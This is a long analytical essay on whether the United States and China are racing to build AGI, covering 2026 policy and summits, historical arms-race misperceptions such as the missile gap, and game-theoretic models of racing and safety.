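Soon after Amodei proposed the entente, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) argued in *The Hopium Wars* that it went against America's own security interests, because nobody knew how to control AGI. If America and China raced to build it, he wrote, "the only winners will be machines". He wanted each country to restrict AGI for its own protection and press ahead with AI tools that people can control. In a later post he described a camp within AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think superintelligence is inevitable. His objection applies to the practical version in general. An advocate who accepts the race in order to add safety rules to it runs the risk that Stein-Perlman saw in lobbying, that officials will take in only half the message.

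In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains what a lead is. One country could have the best models while the other has more robots, factories and electricity. A Chinese lead would be a serious danger if, for example, it let China launch cyberattacks that American systems could not detect or recover from. A slightly better benchmark score would matter much less. This makes it hard to apply a rule that ties the length of a slowdown to the size of the lead, because the length would depend on which lead officials measure.

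Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then imagining it as an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. That is a little unfair, since Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and could dominate democracies if they avoided it. A better, familiar criticism is that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to act while it still can. Bauschard supports this with a 2025 report by FP Analytics.

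Amodei's language also drew a response from China. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Falcucci, in a letter to The Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". He accepted that the export controls might be sound, but would rather talk about what both countries stand to lose. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, supports export controls but objected to Amodei's adversarial framing in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Softer language might help, but China would still know that the controls kept it from buying the chips.

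### A pause by one side or by both

Amodei answers critics who want to stop AI development by arguing that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In the November essay he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. This is a good answer to anyone who wants America to stop permanently while China continues.

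Many supporters of a pause want a joint one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a pause that America and China would both observe and verify, and the other keeps replying that America can't pause alone. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei's remark about authoritarian states similarly fails to address a joint pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Fear of China would not count against such a pause, though Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, still would.

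Lifland does want America to go first, by temporarily pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would be partly to show China that America was serious, and America would then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's rule, but Lifland would find out whether China will agree to a slowdown before planning on the assumption that it won't.

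## Whether the United States and China are running the same race

Lifland wants to find out what China intends, which many people in this debate assume they already know. Anyone who says the two countries are racing is making four claims: that both governments are aiming at AGI, that both are paying for it on the scale of a crash programme, that each is reacting to the other, and that there is a finish line. Some of these claims have much better support than others. The sceptics' usual evidence also needs updating because of what China did in 2026.

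### What each government wants from AI

China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative of 2025. Cowhig (2026), in the translation-blog post *2026*, describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life, rather than a single funding programme. Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long judged AI by what it can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals over the next five years. He sees AI+ as a continuation of how officials imagined the technology six years earlier, "in a very instrumental way".

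The Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026 is a little harder for sceptics to explain, because it includes an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first "consequential" national policy document to mention AGI.

That is still weak evidence of a race. The passage takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, and the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The word "explore" doesn't commit the government to a method or a date. Caixin Global's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". But the same plan promises "extraordinary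 measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The government seems ambitious about AI but noncommittal about AGI.

A government with a secret AGI project would leave it out of its published plans. Rendall and colleagues partly answer this by saying that they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

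Chinese company leaders are more direct. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, now called Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that Tang named this the "Touch High Project". Sceptics often say that Chinese ideas about AGI differ from American ones, and some do. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both think that true AGI needs a body to interact with the physical world. Tang's plan, however, would be familiar to people at OpenAI or Anthropic. It is the clearest recent evidence against the sceptics, though it only shows the aims of one company, not those of the state.

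The American government's aim is not clear either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Neither government has publicly adopted a programme to build AGI first, though several companies in both countries have made that their goal.

### Money, computing power and chips

Transformer illustrates the spending gap by comparing Zhipu, which had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. This comparison makes China look poorer than it is because it leaves out Alibaba, which has set aside 380 billion yuan (about $54 billion) for computing power and AI infrastructure, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026).

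The United States still leads in total national funding for AI. enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting, puts American private funding for AI at $285 billion in 2025. Chinese state-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. That average doesn't include the hundreds of billions of dollars more that the Chinese government and state banks promised in 2025.

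In September 2026 China's industry ministry announced larger plans. Exame reports that the country is to spend 3.8 trillion yuan (about $534 billion) on data centres, networks and other information infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. Computing capacity for AI is to grow from 2,180 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second) in June 2026 to 9,800 by 2030.

$534 billion would pay for 22 Manhattan Projects, by Hammond's estimate of what the original cost. But some of the money is for ordinary networks, and on paper the ministry is planning for growth in computing capacity to slow. Capacity grew by 177% in the year to June, and reaching 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030 would take growth of only about 40% a year. China can exceed its targets, however. The 2017 plan aimed for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and the industry passed 1.2 trillion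 in 2025.

Spending is a poor test of a crash programme, because a rich country can spend heavily on AI without directing it all at one goal, whereas the Manhattan Project had a single product and a single chain of command. Transformer considers centralising computing power necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI, and in spring 2026 it found no concerted move by Beijing to do so. The ministry's September plan comes closer, since it includes clusters of up to 100,000 chips, a size that very few companies can build. These would amount to a state AGI project only if the government also decided which developers used them and for what. Chinese companies don't yet behave like members of one programme. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay for ChinaTalk, that they have little incentive even to share data.

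Chip-making looks much more like a crash programme. In December 2025 Reuters described a state-backed push for advanced chips as China's "Manhattan Project". Engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a kind that only the Dutch company ASML sells, but the prototype had not yet produced working chips. Exame, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that China wants to raise output from fewer than 20,000 wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, to 100,000 within two years and 500,000 by 2030. In February Xi told entrepreneurs and researchers that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings.

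So China does seem to have something like a Manhattan Project, but for the tools that AI depends on. A small piece of evidence suggests that it is preparing for a long competition rather than a sprint. On 20 November Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that expected AGI to settle everything within two or three years would want every good chip it could get. Passing up H200s makes more sense for a government that worries more about depending on foreign chips than about delay. This isn't conclusive, because Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres until Washington moved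 to restrict this in November.

The sceptics' explanations rest partly on China's shortage of advanced chips, so the chip programme also affects how long they will hold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, because of constraints on the industry as well as government policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI widely suits China's industrial strength, sector-specific data and mid-level talent. With fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese labs would be unwise to bet everything on scaling up models to reach AGI.

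Both explanations depend partly on scarcity, and the Chinese government is working hard to end the shortage of chips. If it succeeds, Chinese labs could pursue the American strategy. A supporter of export controls could argue that the controls are what keeps China out of the race. Sheehan's explanation is more likely to hold if the shortage ends, because a government that values AI mainly as an economic tool might go on doing so with plenty of chips.

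### How each side reacts to the other

The best-supported claim is that the two countries respond to each other. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws by itself, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August, Z.AI said it had matched Mythos.

The following month Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article that named Mythos and an OpenAI model with advanced hacking abilities as potential risks to China's critical infrastructure. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* quotes him calling AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". He wanted China to have independent control of key technologies, including chips. In Washington, Bessent has similarly argued that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence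 against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen saw AI's dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. He worried about political rumours, espionage and countries that use national security as a reason to restrict technology, but he didn't warn that America might reach superintelligence first. Beijing is responding to what American companies and officials have already done, and it can match a hacking tool or replace an embargoed chip without wanting to win a race to AGI.

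The term "arms race" fits military AI best. The Five-Year Plan prioritises the Chinese military's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. Hegseth wants much the same for American forces. The two militaries are competing to adopt AI, and that competition can be dangerous even without AGI.

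### How far apart they are

Estimates of the American lead vary by a factor of about ten. Asia Society's figure was two to three months, and ChinaTalk's was six to seven. Researchers at Chinese labs told the Wall Street Journal that they trailed by months or more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump said in September that America was ahead by at least a year and perhaps eighteen months, and that some people thought two years. He was explaining why he wouldn't share American AI with China, which may have led him to estimate high. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to compare, because tests of released models don't measure what companies haven't released.

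Qian thinks many Americans underestimate their country's lead because they look at the wrong things. Chinese models have consistently scored lower than American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. People who expect China to catch up often cite its electricity supply, as Aschenbrenner did, while others cite Chinese researchers returning home from America. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that extra power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

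These are good reasons to doubt that China would overtake America during a short slowdown, which is the question Qian addresses. They are less reassuring over ten years, by which time China may have the chips to use its electricity. Qian also warns against mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, a warning that applies to the ministry's computing targets and the plan for 500,000 wafers.

The size of the gap between the United States and China can't show whether China is racing, because a country that is far behind may still be trying as hard as it can. The gap matters more for what the United States can safely do.

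### Whether there is a finish line

Bessent talks as though the two countries are in a race. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said in September, as quoted in TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*. China's top economic planning body, by contrast, compared AI in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that changed who was rich and powerful without anyone winning a race for them. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Transformer that America has a "heroic narrative" about reaching AGI, in which one lab crosses a frontier into a new era. He doesn't see that narrative in most Chinese discussion.

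The stakes of AI competition can be high even if the race has no clear end point. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. According to Trump, Xi also told him in May that the two countries were "fighting for it" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*). That is Trump's paraphrase of a private conversation, and even if it is accurate, "it" could mean leadership in AI generally. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

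The sceptics' case is incomplete because evidence about what Chinese officials believe can show whether they are pursuing a decisive lead in AI, but not whether such a lead is possible. If self-improving AI did give its first owner a lasting lead, China could fall behind even though its government had never tried to race. The United States could also fall behind if Z.AI's project succeeded before any American equivalent. Whether this could happen depends on the technical arguments about a decisive lead, which Chinese policy documents cannot resolve.

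### The companies' race

Even if the American and Chinese governments are not racing to AGI, American companies appear to be racing each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers this the real race, and that view fits most of the evidence. The companies have AGI as their stated goal, the most money, and the most to lose to each other by slowing down. It also explains why the American lead over China hasn't made them relax. If fear of China were their main motive, a six-month lead should have made them more patient.

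The sceptical sources warrant some caution because they are not independent of each other. Transformer's article is largely based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work too. Z.AI's two-year project also suggests that American and Chinese companies are now racing each other, even if the leaders are still American.

Both governments are also involved. Beijing's city government offers AI companies at one technology park free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, and national officials pressed companies to match Mythos. Washington decides which chips those companies can buy. This might be better described as a race between companies than between two states, with each government helping its own companies and obstructing the other's. An American law that slowed every American company equally would address a large part of that race without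 any Chinese agreement, although it would not slow Z.AI.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington in September they named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and planned the next exchange for November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A separate agreement covered crisis communications between the two militaries. After the meeting Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

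On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected.

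The most concrete result from Shenzhen was an agreement on military AI that Bessent described afterwards. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Liao warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must keep making, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An unwritten promise about "major" operations leaves that problem mostly unsolved. Trump's views on regulation were also unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said he and Xi both wanted it, but at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

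None of this rules out a race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and neither side has accepted any limit on how capable its AI may become. But the meetings do count against the assumption that Beijing will not even talk about AI risk.

### What would show a race between states

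The evidence shows that China and America are rivals in AI, that they react to each other quickly, and that China is making a determined national effort to produce its own advanced chips. The public record does not show the two governments running crash programmes to reach AGI first. It can't rule out a hidden Chinese project, or a change of policy once more chips are available, so it is useful to know what such a change would look like.

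| Sign of a state race to AGI | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An official plan gives AGI a deadline and a budget | China's plan has one passage about "exploring" it; the Genesis Mission order doesn't mention it |
| A government assigns most of its best chips to one AGI project | Neither has visibly done so; China plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips |
| Leading labs' work disappears behind state secrecy | Rendall and colleagues see no controls like those of the nuclear arms race |
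| China buys every advanced chip it can | Bessent reports few orders for H200s |

Some of these signs are more reliable than others. Flerov correctly inferred a Western bomb project from the silence of physics journals, but an AI company may go quiet simply to protect its products. An official mention of AGI is easy to write. Moving chips is stronger evidence, because a government that took them from Alibaba or Microsoft for a single project would slow services that millions of customers use. It would be unlikely to do that just to spread AI through the economy, and the companies that lost their chips would have trouble hiding it.

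## Whether belief in a race creates one

If Washington and Beijing are not yet running crash programmes for AGI, the belief that they are could still bring such programmes about. Critics of the race narrative often call it a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they seldom spell out the steps. There are four:

1. Leaders in one country believe that a rival is racing.
2. Because of that belief they speed up, for example by spending more or dropping safeguards.
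3. The rival notices.
4. The rival speeds up too, although it would not otherwise have done so.

A false belief in a race can become true if it leads one country to speed up and a rival notices and responds. But any of these steps can fail. Leaders may talk about a race but spend the money for other reasons, such as jobs. A rival can't respond to a programme kept secret from it. The rival may also have planned to speed up anyway, in which case the belief was slightly early but didn't cause the race. If a country speeds up because of a false belief and nobody responds, there is no race, though speeding up can still be dangerous.

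Believing that a rival is racing is not enough to make a leader join in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count that belief as only one of the assumptions behind the case for racing. A minister who doubted that AGI was near, or that a lead in it would be decisive, could accept that China was racing and still see no urgent need to follow.

Some experimental evidence suggests that fear of a rival leads people to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it gradually increased the risk to the person who chose it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' unsafe choices reflected their opponent's behaviour, their own early choices,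 their fear of falling behind and their willingness to take risks. Governments may behave differently from people playing a game, and the best evidence about governments comes from the Cold War and the years just before it.

### Einstein's letter and the German bomb

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested in one. The fear was reasonable. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany invaded Poland a month after the letter was signed.

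The letter alone did not produce the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt set up a committee, which received its first federal money, $6,000, in early 1940. He approved a serious programme only on 9 October 1941, by which time scientists had become more confident that a bomb would work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, report that in 1939 and 1940 estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough for the American government to forecast roughly when it would have a weapon. In 1944 the project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

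Germany had dropped out by then, its leaders having decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists he consulted expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

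Fear of a German bomb clearly explains why many of the scientists took part, but it explains much less well why they carried on. Joseph Rotblat, whose own fears had helped start the British project, learned in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and he left. No other scientist resigned for that reason, although Rotblat later said that his colleagues had the same information. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the American government had a nearly finished weapon and was still at war with Japan. It tested the bomb in July.

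The case also fails as an example of the full chain, because Germany never responded to the American project. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, did notice it, and tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. So a mistaken belief about Germany helped start a real race with the Soviet Union. How much it helped depends on when the United States would have built the bomb without the German scare. Congress would have found it hard to justify spending on that scale in peacetime, so the delay could have been several years. But the Cold War would soon have given the United States a new reason to build it.

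### The missile gap

The "missile gap" fits the chain better. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". In November the secret Gaither Report warned President Eisenhower that America was falling behind. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA predicted several hundred Soviet ICBMs, possibly by 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow later in the decade. Several hundred missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the country unable to retaliate.

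In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States had about 40. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked closely with the Air Force, had spent years on how to survive a Soviet surprise attack. He later wrote in his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, that the Soviet leaders had had three years to build a force that could disarm America and had not tried, so they were probably not bent on conquest as he had assumed.

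The American build-up continued regardless, and by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. The Soviet Union first tried a quicker response, putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which led to the crisis of October 1962. It began its own large build-up around 1965. These events follow the expected sequence of belief, action, notice and response.

America was already developing its Atlas missile before Sputnik, so the scare enlarged and hurried an existing programme. Most of the growth, from about 40 missiles to more than 1,000, came after intelligence had corrected the false belief. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the Air Force had plans and contractors, and those commitments outlasted the error. The missile gap is therefore weaker evidence that a false belief can sustain an arms race, but it is still a discouraging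 precedent for anyone who hopes that correcting the belief will end one.

Secrecy prolonged the mistake. The Army and Navy had doubted the Air Force's numbers, but officials sidelined their objections, and the government classified the 1961 correction above top secret.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev wanted his boast to convince Americans that they were hopelessly behind and should give up. But he had no missiles to show them, so they concluded only that they might be behind, which gave them a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner similarly hoped that a visible American lead in AI would persuade China to negotiate. That lead would be real, unlike Khrushchev's, but it would still have to look too large for China to close.

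Mistaken beliefs about a rival contributed to other Cold War build-ups. Between 1954 and 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever built 93, none of which could reach the continental United States and return. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, but in the 1970s Soviet officials assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning them. This was part of their reason for running the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people.

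### When the rival was real

People who collect these cases look for mistaken races, so their list can't show how often a feared race turns out to be imaginary. Sometimes the rival is real and people worry too little.

A government that dismissed every warning as a false alarm like the missile gap would have been wrong about both Sputnik and the Soviet atomic bomb. American officials knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme, but they underestimated it, and Eisenhower gave the American one low priority. After Sputnik's launch he reversed this, and the United States put up its own satellite less than four months later. Americans who thought they had fallen behind in space were right. Officials had also expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

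The better lesson is to find out whether the rival is racing before joining in. In 1961, about four years after the missile gap scare began, satellite photographs showed that the feared Soviet lead did not exist. Hatz notes that scholars who object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons often point out that AI is digital and difficult to detect. If they are right, a mistaken belief that China has an AGI programme, or that it doesn't, could last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

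### Two models of alarm

Historical cases support opposite conclusions about whether to sound the alarm. Political scientists usually describe this contradiction using two models of how countries end up in conflict, which Robert Jervis contrasted in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and watches for weakness. War comes when it decides its opponents lack the strength or will to resist, as Hitler did after Britain and France gave way at Munich in 1938. A country in this position should raise the alarm, arm itself and make its resolve obvious, because concessions invite further demands.

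In the spiral model, both countries mainly want to be safe, but each one's weapons frighten the other. Each also knows its own intentions are defensive, assumes the other knows this too, and so reads the other's build-up as proof of hostility. The usual example is Europe before 1914. In a spiral, alarm increases the danger, and a country should look for ways to reassure its rival without leaving itself exposed.

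Applying the wrong model is harmful because reassurance encourages an aggressor and threats provoke a frightened neighbour. The models differ mostly in their assumptions about what the rival wants, which theory cannot determine.

The idea that belief in a race creates one depends on the spiral model. If China is already determined to dominate through AI, American alarm isn't causing it to race, and may even discourage it. But if China mainly fears dependence and attack, loud American talk of victory gives it a reason to do what Americans feared. In 2026 Beijing pushed companies to match an American hacking tool and replace embargoed chips, which looks more like fear than a drive to dominate. Taiwan makes it hard to be confident about this, because a government can be defensive about technology and still be aggressive about territory.

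### How knowing about a rival changes the risk

Beliefs about a rival include beliefs about how capable it is. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how knowledge of capability affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities matter.

*Capability* is how good a team is at building AI, and is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. *Safety* is how much care a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. *Enmity*, or *e*, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's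 success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. A win is worth *s*, so the team gains *s*ε. But the half of races it would have won anyway are now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

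In the model's solution, teams that know only their own capability each choose a safety level of half that capability, so stronger teams take more care. The stronger team wins. If the two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the larger averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third and the risk is 67%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the risk depends only on the gap between them. If the leader's capability is 0.8 and the other team's is 0.5, the second team can't score more than 0.5 even with no safety, so the leader can take 0.3 of safety and still win. The risk is then 70%. The gap between two random capabilities averages one third, so the overall risk is again 67%.

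The table adds two other settings, worked out from the same formulas.

| Setting, with two teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting, as in the second row, and when teams care less about losing, as in the third. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race has less reason to try. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. When teams know both their own capability and their rival's, they relax if they are far apart but take enormous risks if they are close.

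This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption and let luck affect who wins. In their model, a state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55% if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. A state therefore gains less by cutting corners to get a small lead when *m* is low.

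Luck also affects whether public information about capabilities is dangerous. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, in which the two states are very hostile, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. So the information hazard is worst if a small lead decides the race, as in the strong version of the race narrative about AGI. Suppose China is two to three months behind, as Asia Society estimates. Publishing that estimate would be dangerous, even though it was accurate, if a lead of that size could be decisive, but it would probably help if such leads are temporary.

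Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that risk rises when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This seems to apply to AI, where models from companies in second place also reach the public.

The effect of a gap between rivals depends on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing, more broadly, that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Telling a bitter rival that it is far behind may therefore make it reckless, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a wide gap makes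 the leader careful.

None of these models includes a false belief, but Armstrong and colleagues' example can easily accommodate one. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.2. If the leader knows this, it chooses a safety level of 0.7, and the risk of disaster is 30%. If it wrongly thinks the rival's capability is 0.8, it chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk is 90%. The leader would have won either way, so its mistake triples the risk for no gain, even if the rival never responds to the mistake or knows about it.

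The leader can also make the opposite mistake and think the rival is at 0.2 when it is really at 0.8. The leader again takes 0.7 of safety, which leaves it with a score of 0.2. A rival that knows this can take almost 0.6 of safety and still beat the leader, so the risk of disaster is about 40%, compared with 90% if both had known the truth. This helps explain why security officials and AI safety researchers can look at the same uncertain estimate and want to err in opposite directions.

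### When expecting a race is enough to start one

Another kind of belief is about what the rival will choose to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries, each choosing whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and give up some safety. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

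The outcome depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is larger than *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. The table gives one country's average payoff for a small risk and a larger one.

| Outcome for one country | Risk costs 1 | Risk costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
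| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

When the risk lowers payoffs by 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so beliefs about the rival make no difference. An American official who learned that China was not racing would still want to accelerate.

When the risk reduces a country's payoff by 3, the countries are in a coordination game, with the outcomes ranked as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and beliefs now decide the outcome. Accelerating always adds 2 to a country's expected payoff, but it also causes the loss of 3 if the rival doesn't accelerate. If *q* is the chance that the rival accelerates, that happens with probability 1 − *q*, so accelerating is worthwhile if *q* is above one third. If the loss were 10, *q* would have to be above 80%.

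This is the simplest formal version of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the true chance that China will accelerate is 10%, but American officials put it at 50%. With a risk penalty of 3, they accelerate. China sees this and accelerates too, because its payoff is 3 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Both countries end up with 3 when they could have had 6, and China's acceleration appears to confirm the officials' prediction.

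China's decision in this example rests on the questionable assumption that the loss from catastrophe is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining a race adds no danger. Grace's simple game includes the same assumption, and Abraham and colleagues list it among the things a later model might change. In the example, if a second accelerating country added more than 2 to the loss, China would be better off staying at the baseline, and the belief in a race would not create one. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries share the same information and perceptions, so the mistaken estimate of 50% is an addition to their model.

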